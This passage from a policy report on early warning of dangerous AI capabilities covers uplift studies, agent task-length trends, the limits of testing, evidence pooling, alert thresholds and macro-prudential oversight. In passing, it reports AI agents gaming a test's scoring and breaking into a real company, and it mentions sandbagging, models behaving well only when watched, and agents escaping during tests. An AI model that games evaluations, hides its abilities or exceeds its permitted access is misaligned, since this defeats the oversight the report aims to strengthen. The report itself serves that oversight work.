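The institute also gives some people access to a model and compares them with others who have only the internet. In one study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. The participants did not carry out their instructions, so the result measures only one step towards a weapon.

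The institute tests models as agents on software and cyberattack tasks of different lengths, measured by the estimated time a human expert would need. The best models completed less than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

In most tests, each model attempts each task ten times. That is enough to track an average across many tasks, but too few to rule out rare successes on any one task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, yet an attacker who can try a thousand times would expect 50 successes. For the most dangerous tasks, a supervisor should pay for more attempts.

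The institute also measures safeguards. When it tested two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get around one model's safeguards as the other's for certain kinds of malicious request. A supervisor needs this result alongside the capability scores, because a capability is less urgent when the safeguards around it are strong.

The report shows trends and does not compare individual models or developers. The institute cautions against treating it as a forecast. A supervisor deciding about one model will need that model's results, which may be available only under a confidentiality agreement.

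### Why test results can mislead

A test stops measuring progress when models can do nearly all of it. METR's task suite came close to that point in May 2026, when METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what the suite can measure reliably.

This ceiling can make the lead-time calculation useless. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a supervisor that needs a year to prepare has to raise the alert at an eighth of the dangerous length. A 16-hour ceiling is therefore just high enough for a harm that requires 128-hour tasks, and too low for a harm that requires longer ones.

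Scores also depend on the software around a model, known as a scaffold. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffold added almost 40% to the average success rate of the best model with only basic tools. In the past, a new model with basic tools did not match the previous generation's best agent. A supervisor that tests a new model with a simple scaffold may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

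A model may also cheat by finding a way to score well without doing the task. The attack on Hugging Face was partly a case of this. METR, which published its investigation in August 2026, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. A supervisor that looked only at the score could mistake cheating for skill at the intended task. It could also miss a more serious ability that the cheating revealed, in this case the ability to break into a real company. This is another reason for analysts to read the full record of each run.

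Test results can shift in the other direction if a model can tell that it is being tested. It may behave well only during the test, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it saw no evidence that systems released up to October 2025 tried to do so on their own. Later models may differ. Supervisors can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with the developer's records of real use, but they can't be certain that a model has shown everything it can do.

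All these problems except cheating tend to make models look less capable or less dangerous than they are. A strong result is therefore better evidence than a weak one, provided a check finds no cheating. A supervisor should not treat a failed test as proof that the model lacks the capability.

### Voluntary or compulsory access

The British institute has achieved a lot through voluntary access. Developers get free expert testing and may share more with a partner than with a regulator. Testers can also agree on a new experiment in days, while a legislature may need years to define one.

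When testing is voluntary, a developer can withhold the model that is most important to test. Anthropic reportedly did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release. Whatever the reason, the institute could not require it to. Developers that are in a hurry or expect bad results have the most to gain from skipping the tests, so the models a supervisor tests may be safer than average.

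Voluntary arrangements can also put pressure on developers without giving them clear rules. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damaging its reputation and drawing the attention of security agencies. Under a published legal duty, developers would at least know what they must do and could challenge an unreasonable demand.

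Even when the law requires disclosure, a developer may disclose only the minimum. Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the state's strictest duties begin. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

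Developers may withhold information for fear that a report will leak or be used in a lawsuit. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law, and lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they keep the full version for five years. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested agreements under which government agencies could not use the information in antitrust cases. A supervisor could offer similar protection for the report itself but keep the developer liable for any harm the developer causes, so that no developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous release by reporting it first.

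Developers that disclose nothing may also face legal risk. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A developer that ignored common practice might then find it harder to defend itself in court.

Employees are an important check on both systems because they may know what a developer has left out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for internal reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a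 dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, although outside testers may be among the first to see a dangerous capability. An engineer who trains models may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and it is not illegal for a model to have a new capability. The new protection also doesn't cover reports to foreign bodies such as the British institute. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the new Congress might support federal protection for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting.

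Some lawmakers want to go beyond disclosure and control AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules in place. Neither bill has become law, and Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

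There are good arguments against licensing. Officials would need a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones, but current tests can miss what a model can do, so a licence might give false assurance. Waiting for a licence could also keep a useful model from defenders while foreign developers continue their work. Officials can also abuse power over releases. Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned that they could use even the government's role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

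These arguments are much weaker against a duty to inform. A supervisor can require developers to give notice of large training runs, report incidents promptly and provide access for testing, without having to approve any release. These requirements would cover most of what an early warning system needs from developers. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because a warning a week before publication may be of little use unless someone has the power to delay publication.

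## Combining signals into one estimate

An analyst may have a developer's announcement, three news articles, a test result and a building permit that do not all support the same conclusion. The supervisor needs the analyst to combine these signals into one probability that a particular capability will arrive by a particular date. For example, the supervisor may want to know how likely an AI model is to take control of a hardened test network by 31 March 2027 while a human security team defends it. The analyst can easily count the same evidence twice, so they should find out where each signal came from before calculating the probability.

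### Tracing signals to their origin

Five news reports of one company's claim count as one signal, because they are all wrong if the company is wrong. Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine and The Jakarta Post all covered the Zero Energy results, but the only evidence for those results was AISI's tests. A single bad source can do great damage. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that significant evidence for the 2003 invasion of Iraq came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on biological weapons.

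To trace a signal, the analyst follows links and quotations back to whoever observed the event first-hand, and notes how they observed it. If the same unusual figure appears in two articles, they probably share a source, and a call to one of the reporters may settle whether they do. The analyst groups signals that have the same first observer and counts each group once. If the analyst can't find the first observer, it is safest to assume that the signal shares an origin with the one it most resembles.

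Separate observers can still make the same mistake if they share a method, as Lyptus Research and METR do. Here, two signals count as independent if they would not be wrong for the same reason. Two good tests of the same model will usually agree because the model has the ability, and that agreement is useful evidence.

### Grading the source and the content

NATO's intelligence services grade reports using a code that British naval intelligence developed in the Second World War. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. For example, a surprising claim from a developer with a good record might be B4, and an anonymous video that fits what testers already know might be F2.

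The two grades are useful only if analysts judge them separately. Analysts mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they let the source's reputation determine the information's grade. Grading the information first, with the source's name hidden, helps keep the judgments separate. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from a source with a different origin. An analyst who raises a claim's grade because a second source confirms it, and then also counts that source as a signal, counts the same evidence twice.

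### The calculation

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Each signal then gets a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely we would be to see that signal if the capability is going to arrive by the date than if it is not. A ratio of 1 means the signal tells us nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the capability. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

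new odds = old odds × the likelihood ratio of each independent signal.

Suppose the analyst starts at 10% and then receives three signals about the network question:

- a developer says its model beat a security team in an internal trial (ratio 3)
- a newspaper reports a successful trial at the same developer (ratio 2)
- in the supervisor's own test, a model takes over the network despite an automated alarm system (ratio 4).

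If all three are independent, the new odds are 1/9 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24/9, or about 2.67 to 1. That is a probability of 2.67/3.67, or about 73%.

Now suppose the newspaper got its story from the developer. The second signal adds nothing, so the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 4 = 12/9 and the probability is about 57%. If the reporter had also spoken to an outsider who watched part of the trial, the article would add a little. The analyst would ask how much more likely the article is *given the developer's claim*. A ratio of 1.3, for example, would raise the probability to 63%.

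The number of possible overlaps grows faster than the number of estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that five estimates form ten pairs that may be related, and ten estimates form 45. Most current risk models assume that the estimates are independent, which is rarely justified. An analyst will usually do better with four signals of clear origin than with 20 of unclear origin.

### Where the ratios come from

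With enough past cases, an analyst can estimate a signal's likelihood ratio by counting how often the signal appeared when the outcome followed and when it did not. In the computing test of CSET's forecasts, the software had flagged 64.5% of the clusters that went on to grow exceptionally and 4.8% of those that did not, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was 64.5/4.8, or about 13. But a ratio measured on old data can become almost useless without anyone noticing. In public use, the forecasts may have been hardly better than random picks, and if so, the ratio would have been close to 1.

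For most AI capabilities there is nothing to count, so the analyst has to ask people who know the field two separate questions. If the capability will arrive by the date, how likely is it that we would have seen this signal by now? If it will not, how likely is it that we would have seen the signal anyway? Answers of 90% and 30% give a ratio of 3. People tend to skip the second question, which often matters more. A developer that announces breakthroughs every month would probably have announced one this month anyway, so its announcement has a ratio close to 1.

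Ratios obtained this way are rough, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible values. If the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 5 for the developer's claim and from 2 to 6 for the supervisor's test, the 57% becomes a range from 31% to 77%. The analyst should also vary the starting probability, which can come from a trend or a pooled forecast, provided that it doesn't already include the signals to be added.

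### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many intelligence services teach a different method, analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation too early. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) sets out its eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then the evidence, including evidence that ought to exist but is missing. The analyst then draws a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks how well each piece fits each explanation. After removing evidence that fits every explanation, the analyst ranks the explanations by how little evidence contradicts them. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports the ranking, and names future events that would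 show it to be wrong.

For the network question, the explanations might be that the developer's model can beat human defenders, that it can beat only weak ones, or that the developer is exaggerating. A press release fits all three, so supervisors can disregard it. A failed test in front of a government observer contradicts the first.

The scoring is hard to defend. In the usual version, marks run from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong contradiction, but only the negative marks count. An explanation with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it scores −2. It ranks below an explanation with one mild contradiction and almost no other evidence, which scores −1. The method also doesn't use a starting probability. Dhami (2019) notes that its results will differ from those of Bayes' theorem when the explanations start out far from equally likely, as they do when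 a capability has a starting probability of 10%.

Controlled studies give little reason to expect the method to improve judgement. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which half of 50 intelligence analysts used the method on a problem with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. Those analysts were no more accurate than the others, and they were less consistent. They were much better at telling which pieces of evidence were informative, but this did not improve their answers. Karvetski and Mandel tested 227 people on evidence of uncertain quality, which is closer to what real analysts receive, and again found no advantage. They also report an earlier experiment in which people using the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when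 the overlap was made obvious.

Otzipka and Volbert tested whether the method keeps experts from favouring whoever hires them, a risk for any analyst whose employer wants a certain answer. They told 159 psychologists and psychology students that the defence, the accuser's side or the court had hired them in a child abuse case. Participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the child's statement, and using the matrix did not significantly reduce this effect. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but might have missed a small one.

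The layout may be part of the problem. Dhami and colleagues found that people were less prone to confirmation bias (relying on evidence that supports a hypothesis and neglecting evidence against it) when each hypothesis had its own row, but the standard layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not help. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in their second study did not show the bias, so the method may be meant to fix a problem that many analysts do not have.

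The same criticism applies to the calculation with likelihood ratios. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) also tested a method that takes people through Bayes' theorem step by step, but the method improved neither their accuracy nor their handling of correlated evidence. Training may help somewhat. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts gave probabilities that followed the theorem more closely after brief instruction, though consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. A sensible unit would use the matrix to make sure it has considered other explanations, and the calculation to expose each assumption so that a colleague can challenge it, but it would still seek a second opinion.

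### Asking several people and pooling their answers

The evidence for combining judgements is stronger. Karvetski and colleagues greatly improved accuracy with two simple statistical steps. The first adjusts probabilities that do not add up correctly. If an analyst gives three competing explanations 60%, 40% and 30%, the total is 130%, so the unit subtracts ten points from each. The second averages the answers of several analysts. In the trial with 50 analysts, the two steps together removed 61% of the error, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three people. Averaging also brought random answers closer to the truth, because it pulls extreme values towards the middle, so some of the gain did not come from pooling the analysts' knowledge.

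A supervisor can organise this in an afternoon:

1. Write a question that a stranger could later mark as right or wrong, with a named test and a date.
2. Have each expert answer privately, as a percentage, and give reasons.
3. Circulate the answers and reasons without names.
4. Let everyone revise privately, then take the median and record the spread.

Suppose five experts say 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The median is 50%, and the expert who said 90% should explain why, in case that person has seen evidence the others haven't. Percentages are better than a choice of a few words because they give a finer scale. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists finer scales, better forecasters, training and statistical pooling among the changes that improve forecasts of one-off events.

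Experts who read the same reports make similar mistakes, and adding more of them helps very little. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five experts' estimates reduces the variance to 68% of a single expert's, and averaging twenty reduces it only to 62%. Adding one person with a different kind of evidence, such as a bank's head of security, may therefore improve the estimate more than adding 15 AI researchers.

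People who understand both AI and the field at risk are scarce, according to Jackson and colleagues. Generalists with good forecasting records can partly fill the gap, but participants in their workshop doubted whether such forecasters could judge highly technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Language models are cheaper than human forecasters, and their estimates sometimes track those of human experts. But different models disagree, and all of them do better on subjects that their training data covers well. Asking one model to play ten experts adds, at most, one opinion, and asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is circular. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, recommend treating the output of forecasting models as data for an analyst to compare with other evidence.

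Prediction platforms collect forecasts from many people and score them afterwards, and on some platforms participants bet money. They give a supervisor a forecast that changes daily and a public record of who has been right. It is less clear that they beat a good team of analysts. American intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market, and Mandel (2019), who favours such methods, advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of the claim that it had outperformed traditional analysis. A company with a stake in the outcome can also easily shift the forecast when few people are trading on a question.

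A forecasting platform's forecast is most useful as a starting probability. The platform's users have already seen the press releases and published test scores, so an analyst who multiplies their forecast by likelihood ratios for those signals would count them twice. The analyst should update the forecast only on evidence the public could not see, such as the result of a confidential test.

### Extending a trend

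When a capability has a measurable precursor, the analyst can extend the precursor's trend. Task length is a convenient example because it has grown roughly exponentially. The analyst plots the logarithm of task length against release date for each model that set a record, then fits a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed gives the estimated time until the capability arrives.

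If the best models can handle 16-hour tasks and a certain harm requires 128-hour tasks, the harm is three doublings away, or 12 months at four months per doubling. This estimate has two large uncertainties. The doubling time could be nearer METR's fast estimate of 89 days or its slow one of 196, and the harm might require tasks half or twice as long. The table gives the months until arrival in each case.

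| Task length needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 128 hours | 9 | 12 | 19 |
| 256 hours | 12 | 16 | 26 |

To get a probability, the analyst weights each row and column. With half the weight on the middle row and middle column and a quarter on each of the others, the chance of arrival is 31% within ten months and 81% within 18. Both figures assume that the trend continues. If there is a one-in-five chance that it stalls first, the 18-month figure falls to 65%.

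Software that fits the line will also produce an error band, but usually a much narrower one, because that band too is calculated as if the trend will continue as before. When AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 months, the estimated time for three doublings fell from 24 months to 14. Errors in measuring the current task length matter less. If the true length is 20% lower than measured and the doubling time is four months, the forecast date moves by only about six weeks.

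An analyst can test a trend forecast's uncertainty band by leaving out the last year of data, extending the older trend and checking whether the omitted results fall inside the band. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, so if the band fails this test, the analyst should widen it on both sides. Test scores used to fit the trend cannot also count as separate signals.

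### When the source has something to gain

Some signals are deliberately misleading. A developer has reason to exaggerate what its models can do when it is raising money, and to play down their dangerous abilities when it talks to a regulator. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers publicise successes and leave out failures. Developers may mislead without making false statements, for example by reporting the best of many runs to investors and the result of a weak test setup to officials.

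A source's motives can be hard to judge. A developer that admits its model is dangerous invites regulation, which makes the admission look like strong evidence, but the admission also advertises the model. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of misuse, critics accused it of seeking publicity. Rivals may also have motives for what they say about a developer. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to American developers, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that it could not discuss because of export controls. Both that figure and the 2,048 chips reported for V3's training run could be correct, but a supervisor who relied on either alone could have badly misjudged what DeepSeek would do next.

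Supervisors can guard against biased claims by checking each one against a source that does not share the claimant's motive. A customer's praise in a developer's own press release is not such a source.

| Claim | Likely distortion | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tells investors what its model can do | Overstated | The supervisor's private tests; results from paying customers |
| A developer tells a regulator what its model cannot do | Understated | Tests with better tools; its statements to investors; employees' reports |
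| A company announces new computing capacity | Overstated | Permits, satellite images and audited accounts |
| An open-weight developer publishes benchmark scores | Overstated | Running the model on unpublished tasks |
| A company or government describes a rival's progress | Either way | Tests of the rival's released models; evidence from a third country |

Comparing what a company tells different audiences takes little effort and is often revealing. If a developer tells investors that its agents can work alone for a week but tells the regulator that they need constant supervision, the supervisor can quote both statements in a letter and ask which is correct. Statements in a share prospectus deserve more weight than those in an interview, because investors can sue over them.

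Supervisors who suspect a source of exaggerating should account for that in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the developer in the network example would claim success 90% of the time if its model were good enough and 60% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio of its claim is then 1.5 rather than 3, and the final estimate drops from 57% to 40%.

### A one-page assessment

Intelligence services long resisted stating their conclusions precisely before they learned to do so. Marchio writes in *If the Weatherman Can* that Samuel Wilson, who headed the American Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, asked why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. NIU, a university for American intelligence staff, notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used terms for confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews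 of how analysts express uncertainty.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which contains the current American rules, ties each likelihood word to a range, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. It also forbids analysts from putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes how good the evidence is. We can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% estimate based on one rumour deserves low confidence, because the next piece of evidence could change it a lot. The two are not fully separate, though, since an analyst who is 99% sure can hardly claim low confidence.

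The assessment below follows these rules for the network example, with invented evidence.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Will an AI model take control of a hardened test network defended by a human security team by 31 March 2027? |
| **Estimate** | 57% (likely). Plausible range 31–77%. |
| **Confidence** | Low. Experts guessed the likelihood ratios, and one of the two signals comes from a developer that is raising money. |
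| **Evidence for** | The developer's claim of a successful internal trial (B3, ratio 3). Our own test against an automated alarm system (A2, ratio 4). |
| **Left out** | One newspaper report, which came from the developer. |
| **Evidence against** | No published test shows a model beating human defenders. An alarm system is easier to evade than a person. The starting probability and the second ratio allow for these points. |
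| **Main assumption** | The developer would not have made the claim after a failed trial. If it would have, the estimate falls to about 31%. |
| **What would change it** | An outside tester repeats the developer's result (ratio 3): up to 80%. The model fails ten attempts against our own security team (ratio 0.4): down to 35%. |
| **Change since last time** | Up from 10%, because of the two signals above. |
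| **Dissent** | One analyst would say 35%, because the developer has exaggerated before. |

The estimate needs both the number and the range, because a reader who saw only "likely" would not know that the plausible range extends well into "unlikely". The official who receives the page also needs the entry on what would change the estimate, because it shows which test to pay for next and how far the result could move the estimate towards or away from the alert threshold.

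## Deciding when to raise an alert

Whether a supervisor should warn anyone on an estimate of 57% depends on how burdensome the response would be and how much harm it would prevent. Supervisors should work out the threshold for each response before anyone has a reason to push for or against a particular alert.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose that preparing for a new kind of attack would cost banks 5, in any unit of money, and would prevent losses of 50 if the capability arrives.

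| | The capability arrives | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks prepare** | 5 | 5 |
| **Banks do not prepare** | 50 | 0 |

If the capability has a probability p of arriving, unprepared banks should expect to lose 50p. Preparing costs 5 either way, so it is worthwhile when 50p is more than 5, which means when p is above 10%. In general, the supervisor should act when

p > cost of preparing / loss avoided.

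The loss in this formula is only the damage that preparation would prevent. If an attack would do 80 of damage and preparation would prevent 50 of it, the loss is 50. A late warning leaves less time to prevent damage, so it needs a higher probability to justify the same response. If banks have time to prevent only 20, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the supervisor should look for a cheaper response.

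Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to price, but the rule only requires officials to decide how many unnecessary preparations they would accept to avoid being unprepared once. If they would accept up to nine, the threshold is 10%.

The rule also shows when more evidence is worth gathering. The plausible range around the 57% estimate ran from 31% to 77%. That whole range is above the 10% threshold, so the supervisor should act, and another test would only cause delay. If preparing cost 20, the threshold would be 40%, and a test that could lower the estimate to 35% might change the decision.

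The rule is limited because it treats the choice as now or never. Suppose p is 15% and a test next month will settle the question. If the banks would still have time to prepare fully, waiting costs 0.75 on average (15% of 5), less than the 5 they would spend by starting now. But if the delay means they can prevent only 10 of the 50 in losses, waiting costs 0.15 × (5 + 40) = 6.75 on average, and they should start now.

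### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a supervisor reviews 25 capabilities every three months, or 100 judgements a year. In five of them, the capability is about to arrive. The supervisor detects 80% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others.

| | About to arrive | Not about to arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| **No alert** | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |

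Only about 30% of the alerts are correct. The supervisor is good at telling the cases apart, but cases that don't warrant an alert outnumber those that do by 19 to 1.

The system is still worth having at the costs above. Its 13.5 preparations and one miss cost 117.5, while never preparing would cost 250 and preparing every time would cost 500. But if each preparation cost 20, the 13.5 preparations would cost 270 and prevent losses of only 200, so the supervisor would do better to raise no alerts.

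A second test can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 3.2 hits and about one false alarm, but misses would rise from 1 to 1.8. A sensible compromise is to start cheap preparations after the first test and expensive ones after the second. The supervisor should tell recipients beforehand to expect more than two false alarms for every correct alert from the first test. Otherwise they may stop responding after the first few false alarms.

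### Thresholds for currency crises

The 80% and 10% in this example are invented. Economists estimate such rates from past crises, using the "signals approach" developed by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). When an indicator such as exports crosses its threshold, the signal counts as good if a crisis follows within 24 months and as noise otherwise.

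Researchers then compare indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio:

share of calm months with a signal / share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

In the example above, the ratio is 10/80, or 0.125. It is the inverse of an alert's likelihood ratio, so lower is better.

A supervisor should choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Kaminsky and her colleagues set thresholds to balance false signals against missed crises, and a common way to do this is to choose the threshold with the lowest ratio of false alarm rate to detection rate. However, the threshold with the lowest ratio can have a higher total cost. A stricter threshold that detected only 20% of events, with false alarms in 1% of other cases, would have a better ratio of 0.05, but it would miss four of the five events and raise the total cost from 117.5 to about 210.

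The approach has a mixed record. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, a study for the US Federal Reserve, found that the approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, later work found that it raised many false alarms and could not predict exactly when crises would happen. A rival statistical model was only slightly better.

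Like economists, AI supervisors can fix the event, the threshold and the time window in advance and then count the results, but they have too few cases to calculate thresholds the way economists do. Economists studying currency and banking crises had about 100 cases from 20 countries. A supervisor that had detected four out of five AI events could conclude only that its true detection rate was probably between 28% and 99%.

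An unusual fall in exports can be a warning because exports normally rise and fall, but the best AI test scores nearly always rise, so an alarm triggered by every new record would go off constantly. The threshold also has to be set some distance below the dangerous level, for example at an eighth of the dangerous task length. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in a 24-month warning window, so the window should be close to the time needed to respond.

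Until there are more cases, supervisors will have to rely on expert estimates and the cost rule. They can pool their results across capabilities to learn sooner how often their alerts are right.

### Why developers should not set the threshold

Leaving developers to decide when to raise an alert could fail, even though they usually see the evidence first. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) suggests why. In the model, two rival developers each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both set their thresholds for acting too high because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

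Another reason, according to Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is that a developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds.

The cost rule shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that preparing would cost a developer 5 directly and another 20 because it would fall behind its rivals, and that the developer would bear a third of the 50 in avoidable losses. Its threshold would be 25/16.7, or 150%, so it would not prepare even if it were certain of the threat. If a common rule made its rivals prepare too, it would not fall behind, and its threshold would drop to 5/16.7, or 30%. A supervisor that counted everyone's losses would act at 5/50, or 10%.

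Gan's model also supports common rules. In it, three racing developers get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common limit on the share of resources they put into research would stretch this to 69 months. One developer's restraint does not slow the others. If everyone published capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Confidential reports to a supervisor would not have this effect, because rivals would not see them.

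A public disaster might not do much to slow a race between developers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a limited disaster would do so only if it changed what developers stood to gain or lose, for instance by making them liable for harm.

In the two-developer model, sharing evidence can also backfire if one developer discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe, because its rival may stop trusting shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify them itself. A supervisor can help by collecting all the results, including the reassuring ones, and running the same test on both developers' AI systems. These models of a race are theoretical, so they show how a race could distort thresholds but not how much it does in practice.

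### Warnings that no single developer can see

Before 2008, bank regulators mostly checked banks one at a time and missed risks that the banks shared. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026), Mehta argues that AI oversight has the same gap and proposes a two-layer system to fill it. The system covers models that developers use internally.

The first layer adapts the scheme in which people who find a problem report it to a government coordinator, who alerts defenders. They would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. The working groups that receive the reports would already have response plans.

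The second layer works like the capital that banks must hold against risky loans. Three scores determine how strict a developer's controls have to be:

- Effective compute-at-risk is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the model's autonomy and by its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative red-team hours are the hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access.
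- The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

For example, 400 hours of testing by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions would count as 80, because Mehta's provisional weight for such access is 0.2. The same hours with full access would count as 400, which gives developers a reason to grant testers more access. A model with high compute-at-risk, few weighted testing hours or low robustness would need stronger isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more audits. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities surged, and a dangerous test result could tighten them immediately.

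The correlation signal is the most useful part for early warning because it covers patterns that no single developer can see. The coordinator would raise one if, for example, the same way around safeguards worked on models from two developers, or if several developers crossed a danger threshold in the same period. The coordinator would also track what developers share, including cloud providers, training data, software tools and staff.

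Some correlations will be coincidences. If three developers each cross a threshold at a random time in the same year, there is a 62.5% chance that at least two do so in the same quarter. Developers may also appear to cross together because they use the same faulty test. The coordinator should check for a common cause before raising an alert. If the cause is a shared weakness in the models, the correlation is more serious, because one attack could work on all of them.

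Several of the assumptions Mehta lists behind the proposal look doubtful, including that developers will comply. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European commissioner, on the escapes of AI agents during tests that summer. She confirmed that the companies had filed reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even developers willing to comply cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and a correlation signal requires at least two reports.

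The proposal also assumes that governments will take part. Mehta gives the American role to two Commerce Department bodies but acknowledges that neither can require developers to report incidents. The proposal would therefore start as a voluntary pilot.

The scores also have to measure something real, and nobody has yet calibrated them. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems, so a model's score could fall when a rival released a more autonomous one, without the model becoming any less dangerous. Developers could also choose favourable assumptions, as banks have done. Bank regulators responded by requiring that a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta similarly proposes that developers publish a standard score beside their own.

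Mehta concedes that the comparison with banking has limits, because capability has no balance sheet to audit, markets do not continually reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can rescue the system after a failure. A supervisor could start using the reporting layer and the correlation signals now, but should test the scores for some time before tying any controls to them.

### Qualified alerts in the European Union

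The EU already has an alert that requires a decision. A scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and state the facts and reasons behind it.

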